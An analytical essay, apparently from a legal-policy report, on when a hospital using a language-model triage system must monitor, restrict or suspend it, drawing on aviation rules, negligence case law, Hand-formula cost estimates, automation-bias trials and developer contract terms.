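Monitoring can be worthwhile even when nobody switches anything off. A self-driving car might be required to stay a metre away from pedestrians, and each time it comes closer, engineers learn that something is wrong before anyone gets hurt. At the triage desk, the share of ratings that nurses overrule could serve the same purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model of aircraft fleets in which finding and repairing faults made flying significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet kept flying after a fault was found and some repairs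 were imperfect.

### Standards for AI in functional safety

Standards bodies are still working out how to apply these methods to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. As a technical report, it describes methods but does not set requirements.

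Its planned successor, TS 22440, has three parts. ISO/IEC registered the first, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance in part two includes using conventional technology to keep an AI system safe, as Bloomfield and Rushby favour. The third, on examples, was still a committee draft when the ISO/IEC comment period closed on 11 April 2026. TS 22440 covers all types of AI, with details on machine learning, so it does not exclude language models as the US banking guidance does. A hospital choosing a triage system in spring 2026 could read the 2024 report but had no finished requirements to apply, and a court deciding what care was reasonable would have had none to consider.

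### Fatigue and alcohol in aviation

Aviation law also restricts people in temporary states that make errors more likely. The FAA's *Fitness for Duty* (2012) describes how airlines and pilots share responsibility for managing fatigue. The airline must give the pilot a real opportunity to rest, and the pilot must use it to sleep. Before each flight, pilots must state that they are fit for duty. If a pilot arrives for duty too tired to fly safely, the airline may not assign the flight and the pilot may not accept it. If a pilot later reports becoming too tired, the airline must remove and replace them.

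The law sets no level of fatigue at which a pilot becomes unfit. One pilot asked the FAA whether pilots could certify themselves fit for a flight that would end after they had been awake for 18 hours. The FAA's *Clarification of fitness for duty standards under 14 C.F.R. § 117.5* replied that no objective, scientific measure of fatigue exists, so pilots have to judge, with the help of training, whether they can do the job at the highest level of safety. But fatigue reduces a person's ability to assess risk, as the FAA notes. The agency therefore encourages, but does not require, colleagues to tell the airline when a pilot looks too tired to fly.

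Fixed limits apply however alert a pilot feels:

- Pilots must have at least 10 hours of rest before a duty period, including the chance of 8 hours' uninterrupted sleep.
- They may fly no more than 100 hours in any 28 days or 1,000 hours in a year, under the eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations*. The limit binds the airline that schedules the flight and the pilot who accepts it.
- With a standard crew, a duty period that starts between midnight and 4 a.m. and includes one or two flights can last at most 9 hours, according to the eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*.

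An airline can exceed the limits if the FAA approves a system that is at least as safe. The eCFR's *§ 117.7 Fatigue risk management system* requires such a system to monitor crew fatigue and collect reports of it. Simple limits are the default, and an airline that wants more freedom has to monitor more closely. A hospital could apply the same principle by starting a new AI session for every patient unless it had measured how longer sessions affect the error rate.

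The rules on alcohol rely much less on self-report, because alcohol is easy to measure. The eCFR's *§ 91.17 Alcohol or drugs* bars anyone from acting as a crew member within 8 hours of drinking, while under the influence, or with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.04 grams per 100 millilitres or more. The 8-hour rule applies without a test, even to someone who feels sober.

An airline must not let an employee do safety-sensitive work if it has "actual knowledge" that the employee is over the alcohol limit. That rule alone would give airlines a reason not to check, but the eCFR also requires them to run unannounced random tests, equal each year to 25 per cent of the staff concerned, or 10 per cent when violations across the industry are rare. The EU AI Act's duty to suspend a dangerous system has a similar gap, but unlike the alcohol rules, the Act sets no minimum for monitoring and leaves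 the amount to the developer's instructions.

Airlines must also test an employee when a trained supervisor reasonably suspects a violation. The suspicion must be based on specific observations of appearance, behaviour, speech or smell, and someone other than the supervisor must give the breath test. An employee who shows signs of impairment must stop work until a test gives a result below 0.02, or until the next scheduled duty period at least 8 hours later. The airline may not impose any further penalty under these rules based on appearance alone.

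### How far the comparison holds

The alcohol rules suit language models better than the fatigue rules do. A model's self-reports are unreliable, so a duty triggered only by a self-reported problem would protect almost nobody. The hospital has to rely on outside tests, observation by staff, and fixed limits. Fixed limits are less useful for models than for pilots, because tiredness builds up with hours awake, while a model can go wrong at the second message of a new conversation.

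Engineers can rely on known failure rates, independent monitors and a safe state, but each of these is only partly available for a language model. The hospital can measure the error rate of one version in one use. A new version needs a new measurement, and the old figures are little help in predicting how often updates will be bad. A standard valve has a longer and more relevant history.

Independent monitors exist, but the most sophisticated may not be the most independent. In *Control systems*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive recommends guarding against shared failures with different technologies, physical separation and separate maintenance, and prefers simple solutions to complex ones. A probe that reads the triage model's hidden states meets none of these recommendations very well. A second language model is more separate, but it may have learned the same false rule about chest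 pain from similar text. A nurse, a list of fixed rules and a set of past cases with known outcomes have less in common with the triage model.

Whether there is a safe state depends on the work. A law firm can usually stop using a degraded model and finish the document in the morning. A triage desk, like an aircraft in flight, can't just stop, because patients keep arriving and somebody has to sort them. The hospital therefore has to provide the safe state through its staffing. Airlines make most decisions about broken equipment before take-off, when the plane can still stay on the ground. A hospital could likewise run its test cases before each night shift, while there is still time to call in another nurse.

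### An equipment list for the triage desk

The following list applies the aviation model to the invented hospital. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real hospital would set them from its own error rates. The last column states when normal work may resume, as aircraft lists and alcohol rules both do.

| Observed condition | Permitted use | Fallback | Normal use resumes when |
|---|---|---|---|
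| Patient outside the tested groups, such as a child | No rating | Nurse assesses the patient | The hospital has tested the model on that group |
| Link to patients' records down | Model summarises the patient's answers but gives no rating | Nurse asks about medicines and history, then rates | The link works and a test case retrieves the right record |
| One monitor alarm | Rating hidden for that patient | Nurse assesses that patient next | The next patient arrives |
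| Five alarms in 20 cases, or six errors in the daily test | No ratings for anyone | Nurses sort by hand and call in a colleague | Two new sets of 100 past cases each give five errors or fewer |
| New model version | Model runs in the background with its ratings hidden | Nurses sort by hand | Same two tests |
| Monitor not working | Ratings for at most 12 hours, with a nurse checking each one | Nurses sort by hand after 12 hours | The monitor passes its own test |
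| Model degraded and too few nurses on duty | Ratings can move a patient up the queue but never down | Nurses sort by hand, with fixed rules for danger signs | Extra staff arrive, and the full restriction then applies |

The list calls for two clean tests before normal use resumes because a single clean test is weak evidence. A model that still rated 8 in 100 patients wrongly would pass one 100-case test about 18 per cent of the time, but two in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. The alcohol rules also set a stricter limit for return than for removal, since an employee who violates the 0.04 limit must test below 0.02 to come back.

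The last row covers the night when tired nurses would rate 12 in 100 urgent patients too low and the degraded model would underrate 8 in 100. If the nurses still sort every patient and the model can only raise a patient's priority, an urgent patient waits too long only when both rate that patient too low. If their mistakes were unrelated, that would happen to about 1 urgent patient in 100. The real figure would be higher because vague symptoms mislead both nurses and models. The extra patients marked as urgent would also make everyone in the queue wait longer.

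## What monitoring and restriction would reasonable care require?

Reasonable care would probably require a hospital to test its triage model regularly, have people check some of its ordinary ratings, and stop using it when there is strong evidence of a fault. Whether the hospital must also monitor each case for signs of a degraded state depends on the burden of reviewing each alarm and how many errors the reviews prevent. This section assumes that the hospital owes the patient a duty of care, so the only issue is breach.

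### What the hospital should have foreseen

A court judges the hospital by what it knew or should have known at the time. In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a spinal anaesthetic had paralysed two patients in 1947 after disinfectant seeped into its glass ampoules through invisible cracks. The first published warning of this danger came in 1951, so the Court of Appeal found no negligence. A hospital that stored its ampoules the same way after the warning would have had a much weaker defence.

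But doctors do not have to read everything. In *Crawford v Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), a patient lost the use of an arm because of its position during an operation. An article in *The Lancet* had warned about that position six months earlier, but the Court of Appeal found that the anaesthetist was not negligent for missing it. Ignoring a well-known and well-proved warning could be negligent.

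By these standards, a hospital could hardly call a faulty update unforeseeable in late 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their own faults in 2025. It needs to have foreseen only that the service might get worse without notice and harm patients, not that a compiler bug would be the cause. The evidence that models do badly when facts arrive one at a time is also strong, but most of it is in computer science papers, so a hospital might be excused for missing it for a while. A company that sells triage systems would have less excuse. The evidence that frightened patients cause errors is probably too weak to require any restriction yet.

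A notice from the developer or repeated complaints from nurses remove most of the doubt, because they give the hospital actual knowledge of the problem.

### When hardly anyone takes the precaution

A hospital's argument that few others monitor language models for degraded states may fail, as the American shipping case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) shows. In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Weather reports had led four other tows to take shelter on the way. The two tugs missed the radio forecasts because the only radios on board belonged to the crew and did not work.

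According to the extracts from the judgment in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held the tugs liable for lacking suitable radios, even though only one company supplied its tugs with them. A suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and a great protection to the barges. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard" does not excuse omitting them.

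That sentence went further than the case required. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes sailing without a radio as common practice, but the court found no custom either way, since some tugs had radios and others did not. Hospitals similarly have no custom if some test their models every day and others never do.

A daily test on past cases is quite similar to the radio. At the price per conversation in Laban and colleagues' experiment, 100 test cases would cost about $2.50 a day, plus the time someone spends reading the results. Starting a new session for each patient costs even less. A probe is less like the radio because it is less dependable and needs retraining after each update. A court would therefore more readily blame a hospital for lacking a daily test than for lacking a probe. A hospital that bought a monitor and let it stop working would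 be in much the same position as the tugs.

English law gives professional practice more weight. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains the *Bolam* test, under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of opinion in their profession accepts. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) expects *Bolam* to remain central when clinicians use AI. *Bolam* should protect a nurse who relies on a rating in a way that responsible nurses accept, but it is less clear that it protects a manager who decides against a daily test, because that decision is hardly a clinical judgement.

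### Standards and the hospital's own rules

Voluntary standards can affect a negligence case. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts consider what was reasonable as well as what was usual, so a framework such as the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can carry legal weight. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that the framework calls for organisations to define and document how people will oversee their AI systems. A hospital that had done this could show that it had a process, but this would not settle whether the process was good enough, and the documents would be of little help if nobody read the alarms.

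In English medicine, guidance from NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, and from the Royal Colleges, the doctors' professional bodies, would probably matter more. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the likely failures listed in the UK Legal Statement include too little testing, not understanding the technology's limits, and poor human oversight. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the Statement as saying that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's outputs "is likely to be found negligent". Oversight may include identifying and dealing with the risk of errors and bias. This is close to a duty to monitor, but it applies to output in general and sets no frequency or threshold.

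A hospital's own rules can also count against it. Suppose its policy is to stop showing ratings after five alarms in 20 cases, and a night manager leaves the model running after nine alarms. The policy is evidence that the hospital recognised the danger and had a workable way to respond. American courts generally let a jury consider such rules but do not treat them as the legal standard, partly because that would give companies a reason to write weak ones. The hospital could still argue that its rule was stricter than reasonable care required.

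Clyde & Co advises defendants to preserve evidence about staff training, system validation, warnings and the degree of human oversight. The most useful record to keep about a threshold would be the calculation used to set it.

### The Hand formula

Hand later put the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper* into algebra. In the Second Circuit's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), the barge *Anna C* was moored in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew carelessly adjusted the barge's lines, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, who was responsible for looking after it, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

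Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

In other words, the owner must take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. When a precaution only reduces the risk, *P* is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm.

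Hand noted that the danger from a barge varies with time and place, and is greater when a storm threatens. The bargee could not be expected to stay aboard all the time, but in a crowded wartime harbour it was fair to require someone aboard during daylight working hours. By the same reasoning, a hospital may have to watch its model more closely on the night after an update than in an ordinary week.

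The court also treated the collision and the sinking separately. The tug's crew would probably have ignored the bargee's protests, so his absence did not cause the collision, and the barge's owner could recover all of the collision damage. But he would have found the leak, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Similarly, a hospital may be unable to prevent a developer's bad update, yet still be responsible for injuries that happen after the point when reasonable monitoring would have revealed the problem.

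Courts seldom have reliable numbers for the formula, and English judges usually weigh the same factors without algebra. Some scholars also object to deciding what people owe each other by adding up costs. The calculation still helps a hospital decide, before anyone is hurt, where to spend its money.

### Are the alarms worth reviewing?

The example monitor raises 650 alarms a month, 160 for cases in a degraded state and 490 for normal ones. Suppose the model makes a serious error in 5 per cent of degraded cases and 1 per cent of normal ones. These rates cover all patients, so they are lower than the earlier rates for urgent patients. Reviewing a case costs $20 and catches half of the serious errors. Each missed error costs $10,000 on average, a low figure based on the assumption that most of them delay treatment without causing lasting harm.

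On average, the flagged cases contain 12.9 serious errors, 8 in the degraded cases and 4.9 in the normal ones. Reviewing all the alarms costs $13,000 and prevents about 6.5 of these errors, avoiding $64,500 in losses. A hospital that installed the monitor but ignored its alarms would clearly fail Hand's test.

| Cases reviewed each month | Cost of review | Errors prevented | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
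| The 650 flagged cases | $13,000 | 6.5 | $64,500 |
| 650 cases chosen at random | $13,000 | 3.5 | $35,100 |
| All 10,000 cases | $200,000 | 54 | $540,000 |

Random reviews are also worth their cost, so the monitor's benefit is only the extra errors it catches compared with random review, about 2.9 a month, worth $29,400. If the monitor cost more than that to run, the hospital would do better to drop it and review 650 cases at random.

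In this example, 98 of the month's 108 serious errors occur when the system is working normally. Even a perfect monitor, followed by perfect review of every degraded case, would prevent only the other 10. Monitoring for degraded states therefore cannot replace general checking. On these figures, Hand's formula supports reviewing every case.

The hospital may not have enough nurses to do that. If $20 pays for 15 minutes of a nurse's time, 650 reviews would take about one full-time nurse and 10,000 about fifteen. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes a formality when reviewers persistently have more material than they can handle. A hospital with one nurse to spare would prevent more errors by having that nurse review the flagged cases properly than by asking existing staff to glance at everything.

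### What would change the answer

A case is worth reviewing if its chance of containing a serious error is greater than *c* ÷ (*r* × *L*), where *c* is the cost of a review, *r* the share of errors it catches, and *L* the loss from each error. In the example, this threshold is 20 ÷ (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.4 per cent. The chance of a serious error is about 2 per cent in a flagged case and 1 per cent in any other case, so both kinds are worth reviewing.

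If the threshold lies between 1 and 2 per cent, only the flagged cases are worth reviewing. Any one of these changes would have that effect:

- A review costs $75 because a doctor has to examine the patient again.
- Reviewers catch only 15 per cent of serious errors.
- Each error costs $3,000.

If an error costs less than about $2,000, even the alarms are not worth reviewing. If an error costs $1 million, the hospital should review every case and look for further precautions.

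If the model were more reliable in its normal state, degraded states would cause a larger share of its errors. If the normal error rate fell to 0.1 per cent and the degraded rate stayed at 5 per cent, the normal and degraded states would each produce about 10 errors a month. Reviewing the alarms would then avoid about $42,000 of harm, while reviewing 650 random cases would avoid about $6,400, less than half the cost of that review. At the original error rates, degraded states would cause half of the errors only if the system were degraded in one case in six.

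The calculation also treats every alarm separately, which undervalues the monitor when degraded cases come one after another. If one bad update caused all 200 degraded cases, the monitor would raise five alarms after about six of them, and the hospital could switch to sorting the other 194 by hand. If the nurses made serious errors at the model's normal rate of 1 per cent, the switch would prevent nearly eight errors, worth about $78,000 before the cost of the extra nursing. Reviewing the alarms one by one would prevent only four.

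### How often reviewers catch errors

The assumption that reviewers catch half of the serious errors is probably optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. If nurses caught a quarter, reviewing the 650 alarms would prevent about 3.2 errors, worth $32,250 in total, still well above the cost.

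The figure was somewhat better in real clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model commented on clinicians' notes in 2024. A panel of physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and in 67 of those cases the harmful advice appeared in the final notes. Clinicians therefore kept it out of the notes in about 42 per cent of the cases, although they may have ignored some of it without recognising the danger.

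People can also perform worse with bad advice than with good advice. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers, and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the group with unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the whole adjusted gap came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

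*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested whether warnings help. In it, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in general tests, plus an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. The group that saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

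The ratings worked much like a monitor, so the trial is good evidence that an alarm can improve a person's review. It did not separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the warnings about each case. It also had no group with error-free advice, so it can't show how much of the harm from errors in the advice the warnings prevented.

Experienced radiologists resist bad advice better than inexperienced ones, but it still lowers their accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, so the radiologists had some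 reason to trust the rest.

A specialist with time to work through a complex case may have a better chance of noticing a model's errors than a triage nurse with forty people waiting. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of the responses from AMIE, Google's experimental medical model. Cardiologists who used the model identified most of its hallucinations, and the combination led to fewer errors overall.

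*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. If vague symptoms mislead both the nurse and the model, the nurse may approve most of the ratings that need correcting. A hospital can check for this by having nurses rate past cases without seeing the model's answers, then counting the errors that the nurses and the model share.

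### Why a person's presence isn't enough

A hospital cannot assume it has taken reasonable care just because a nurse sees every rating. The AI governance lawyer Nanda Min Htin makes this argument in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s online Digest. People watching a system that is usually right stop paying close attention, and are then least able to act when it fails. Before Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 crashed in 2021, the pilots did not notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned.

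The person supervising an AI system may also take the blame for its bad design. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. A triage nurse could be in a similar position if the hospital expected her to catch errors but gave her ten seconds per patient.

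Htin proposes that a deployer should be negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the work around human limits. At the triage desk, that could mean three things:

- The nurse records her own rating before she sees the model's, and the system asks her to reconcile any difference.
- The screen shows when a patient is unlike those in the model's training data.
- Training includes sessions in which the model invents facts or shows bias, so that staff learn what failure looks like.

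The first of these would also help the hospital monitor the model, since a sudden rise in disagreements may mean that the model has changed. But it takes more of the nurse's time and may remove much of the reason for having the model.

Courts have not adopted Htin's standard, and part of the argument goes too far. Htin writes that if a deployer skips cheap design steps and serious harm follows, the breach will be mathematically evident. But Hand's formula also depends on how probable the harm was before the accident. A cheap precaution against a very unlikely injury may not be worth taking.

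A hospital can compare a model's answers with biopsy results or what later happened to the patients, without knowing how the model reached them. It can do this even when the model detects patterns in a scan that no doctor can see, although Htin also suggests that the burden of checking approaches infinity in such cases.

### Choosing a restriction

The restrictions below are in rough order of how much of the model's usefulness the hospital gives up.

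| Restriction | What it can help with | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to staff | Inattention | The model's errors, unless staff act on the warning |
| Fresh conversation | Errors caused by earlier text | Faulty updates and bad thresholds |
| Human review | Errors the reviewer can recognise | Errors they share, and overload |
| Narrower tasks | Tasks the model is doing badly | Errors in the remaining tasks |
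| Another model | A fault in one version or service | Errors that both models make |
| Suspension | All of the model's errors | The fallback's errors and delays |

A warning is the weakest restriction because it works only if staff act on it. The 2026 trial supports warnings about particular recommendations, but a permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives a nurse no reason to treat one rating differently from another.

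Starting a fresh conversation is so easy that the hospital should do it for every patient, without waiting for an alarm. If the system degrades in the middle of an assessment, the hospital needs to give the new session a complete statement of the facts, or the patient may have to start again.

Narrowing the model's tasks works best when the hospital knows which ones have gone wrong. The hospital could keep the summaries and hide the ratings, for example, but if the fault were missing information, a nurse might rely on a summary that left out the patient's blood thinner.

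Switching to another model lets patients keep getting quick ratings, but the replacement needs its own baseline in the same use. The hospital has to test it before it is needed and check that it does not fail on the same cases as the original. A second model used only as a reviewer may also miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models checking clinical notes were much worse at noticing what was missing than at checking what was there, and none of the five kinds of remedy tested fixed this.

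Suspension is appropriate when a fault affects many patients or when nobody can tell which tasks are safe. If the hospital has reliably diagnosed the fault, it should normally choose the lightest restriction that deals with it. If it doesn't know the cause, it has less reason to trust a partial remedy.

### When restricting the model does more harm

Switching the model off helps patients only if the fallback is better. Let *b* be the model's error rate at baseline, *d* its rate when degraded, and *n* the rate of nurses sorting by hand. If *q* is the chance that the model is now degraded, its expected error rate is *b* + *q*(*d* − *b*). Sorting by hand produces fewer errors if

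*q* > (*n* − *b*) ÷ (*d* − *b*).

With the earlier rates for urgent patients (*b* = 2, *d* = 8 and, for rested nurses, *n* = 3 in 100), sorting by hand is better if the chance of a degraded state exceeds one in six. A single alarm puts that chance at about one in four, which is just enough to justify hiding the rating for that patient. If the nurses' rate were 5 in 100, the chance would have to exceed one half, so the hospital should wait for a cluster of alarms or a failed daily test. At the tired nurses' rate of 12 in 100, sorting by hand would be worse even if the model were certain to be degraded.

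The formula leaves out delay. If sorting by hand makes everyone wait longer, the hospital needs stronger evidence before it suspends the model. A law firm that waits until morning may lose only some money, so it can suspend its model on weaker evidence.

Suspending a model can also remove its benefits. In the Kenyan clinics, the model put harmful recommendations into 67 final notes, but in 118 cases it led clinicians to remove a risk from their own first version. The risks may have differed in severity, so these numbers do not prove that the model was beneficial overall. But a hospital that counted only the 67 notes would overestimate the benefit of switching it off.

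Avoiding AI can also be careless under English law. The UK Legal Statement says that a professional may breach their duty by failing to use AI if a reasonable colleague of similar rank and specialism would have used it. One of its examples, as Mills & Reeve reports, is a radiologist who does not use a system that is highly effective at finding cancerous tumours and available at a reasonable cost. The others are an auditor who does not use AI to check a very large number of similar transactions for fraud, and a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider AI for reviewing a mass of documents.

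These examples do not require anyone to keep using a degraded system. The argument for using the radiologist's tool is that it works well, so evidence that it no longer does removes that argument. But a hospital that switched off a good model at every alarm would have a much weaker reason for doing so, since about three-quarters of the alarms are false. A patient harmed while waiting for an overworked nurse could argue that suspending the model was itself negligent.

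The duty to use AI may also be narrower than the Statement's examples suggest. Amelie Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that better average performance creates a duty only if the institution has endorsed the system and doctors have enough information about it to judge when to rely on it. On this view, a nurse would have no duty to consult a model that the hospital had properly suspended. Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* adds that a hospital might defeat a claim that it should have bought AI by arguing that courts should not decide how hospitals divide limited budgets.

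In England, the Compensation Act 2006 allows a court deciding what precautions a defendant should have taken to consider whether requiring them would prevent or discourage a desirable activity. A hospital that left a degraded model running on a bad night could rely on the Act in its defence. But it would need figures for its own nurses as well as for the model, and few hospitals are likely to have measured how often their nurses rate urgent patients too low at four in the morning.

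Those figures may also get worse as staff grow used to the model. *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* (Harvey, 2025) describes a study in which experienced doctors who had used AI to look for colon cancer did worse without it. If nurses lose skill in the same way, a hospital that rarely sorts patients by hand will have a weaker fallback each year. Reasonable care may therefore include regular shifts without the model, at quiet times and with enough staff, so that nurses keep their skill and the hospital can measure their error rate.

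## Who should carry the duty when only the developer can see inside the model?

The developer and the deployer should share the duty. The developer should look for faults inside the model and tell deployers about them. The deployer should decide whether the model is good enough for its own use, and stop using it when it isn't. Standard contracts don't support this division well, because they make the deployer responsible for checking the outputs but entitle it to little of the information it needs to do so.

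### The moral case on each side

The hospital chose to use a language model for triage, which saves it time or money, though its nurses could have kept sorting patients by hand. It knows that some of the people at the desk may be dying, which the developer of a general model may not know. It can take the ratings off the screen in a minute. The patients had no say in the decision to use the model and can't check its ratings. Someone who exposes other people to a risk for their own benefit, and can end the risk at any time, has a strong moral reason to monitor it.

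The developer profits too, and it alone can read the hidden states of a rented model, find the cause of a fault and fix it. It can also spread the cost of injuries by charging all its customers slightly more, whereas one large award might ruin a small clinic. However, Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) points out that one defect in a widely used model may affect thousands of users at once and produce many claims. This weakens the cost-spreading argument, because a developer could absorb the cost of scattered accidents more easily than that of a single update that injures patients in hundreds of hospitals.

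The developer and the deployer can both be to blame for the same injury, so a good argument for blaming one does not excuse the other. It is harder to decide what each of them should be required to do.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. A court can use Hand's formula to help decide whether a precaution was worth taking, and Calabresi's principle to help decide who should have taken it.

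Suppose 500 hospitals use the same triage system, and a thorough test of each update takes $20,000 of doctors' time. If the developer runs the test once, it costs $40 per hospital. If every hospital runs it, the total is $10 million. Calling in another nurse, on the other hand, takes the hospital a few minutes, and the developer can't do it at all. The principle therefore gives different answers for different tasks:

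| Task | Who can do it more cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reading hidden states | Developer | A hospital that rents the model has no access to them |
| Testing an update before release | Developer | One test serves every customer |
| Measuring errors at this desk | Deployer | It has its own patients' outcomes |
| Deciding how many alarms to act on | Deployer | It knows its staffing and what an error costs |
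| Hiding ratings or ending a session | Deployer | It controls the desk |
| Correcting the fault | Developer | It controls the model and the servers |

Detection and response also depend on each other. The hospital would have less reason to keep a fallback ready if only the developer were liable, and the developer would have less reason to look for faults if only the hospital were liable.

Several groups have arrived at a similar rule. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) advises companies to allocate risk to the party in control. A panel described in ACT \| The App Association's *Distributing Risk in the AI Value Chain* (2025) discussed shifting accountability according to what each party knows and can do about a risk. *Unpacking the AI Stack* (2025), from the software industry group BSA, notes that a company's role affects what it knows and its ability to fix problems. But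 "control" can mean control of the model, the application built on it, or the decision to keep using them, so two companies could accept the rule and still blame each other.

The division may also change as systems do more without supervision. Pinsent Masons reports that, on the UK Legal Statement's reasoning, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. The Statement also gives commercial customers a reason to step in when errors first appear, because if they don't and later sue over their own losses, a court may reduce their damages.

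### What the deployer needs to be told

Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, observe that AI supply chains lack the practices that make it easy to identify, isolate and correct failures elsewhere. For a hospital to do its part, the developer would have to supply at least four things:

- Notice before the model changes, and immediate notice of any fault.
- A fixed version, which the hospital can keep using while it tests the next one.
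- Published limits, such as the error rate in long conversations and the groups of patients the developer tested.
- Signals of the system's state, for instance a risk score from the developer's probe with each rating.

Developers have to give notice of more than new versions. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, points out that developers also change safety layers and standing instructions after release. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later. Unannounced changes can harm users even when the system isn't making factual errors. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) cites a study of an AI companion app whose developer changed its behaviour without telling users. The share of posts about mental health in the user community then rose about fivefold.

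Keeping a model's version fixed solves only part of the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered business customers dated versions of their models. These would protect a hospital from an update like the one that made GPT-4o too agreeable, but would not have protected it from the three faults Anthropic had in 2025, which involved no new model.

A developer could misuse signals to protect itself. If it flagged 30 per cent of ratings, it could claim to have warned the hospital about almost everything, and the hospital would have 3,000 alarms a month on file that it could not review. Signals are useful only if the developer also states how often they are wrong in comparable work and lets the hospital set the threshold. Chaturvedi and colleagues regard the choice of threshold as a decision about accountability as well as a technical one, and recommend recording the reasons for it.

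Deployers also have to send information to the developer. If a hospital shared the results of its daily tests of the AI system, the developer would have better evidence than the ordinary-looking complaints that Anthropic was slow to act on in 2025.

### What the standard contracts provide

The standard business terms of two leading developers provide little of this. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's Services Agreement, in its May 2025 version, deal with the main points as follows:

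| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs | The customer decides whether they suit its use and where people must review them | The customer is solely responsible |
| Accuracy | No warranty | No guarantee, though the service must materially match its documentation |
| Notice of changes | For new prices and terms; no promise about model behaviour | If an update "materially reduces" functionality |
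| Limit on damages | The previous 12 months' fees, even for negligence | The previous 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Protection from other people's claims | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |

Neither contract entitles the customer to a signal from the model's hidden states. OpenAI's promise to notify customers when an update makes the service worse is the closest to what a hospital needs, but it depends on OpenAI noticing the decline, and it does not cover server faults. A notified customer has five business days to decide whether to end the contract and must then give 30 days' notice, so the right to leave does little for patients already waiting for care.

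OpenAI's warranty could become more valuable if its documentation were more specific. For example, if OpenAI documented an error rate for long conversations, a degraded state might breach the contract. A fluent wrong answer probably isn't a breach when the documentation only describes features.

These are standard terms, and large customers can ask for better ones. Morgan Lewis reports that sophisticated customers increasingly seek measurable accuracy standards, testing obligations and meaningful remedies, while suppliers resist guaranteeing outcomes and want exceptions for problems caused by customers' inputs and misuse. The contracts also don't bind patients, who never signed them. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, no contract can reduce what a developer owes an injured person.

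### The squeezed middle

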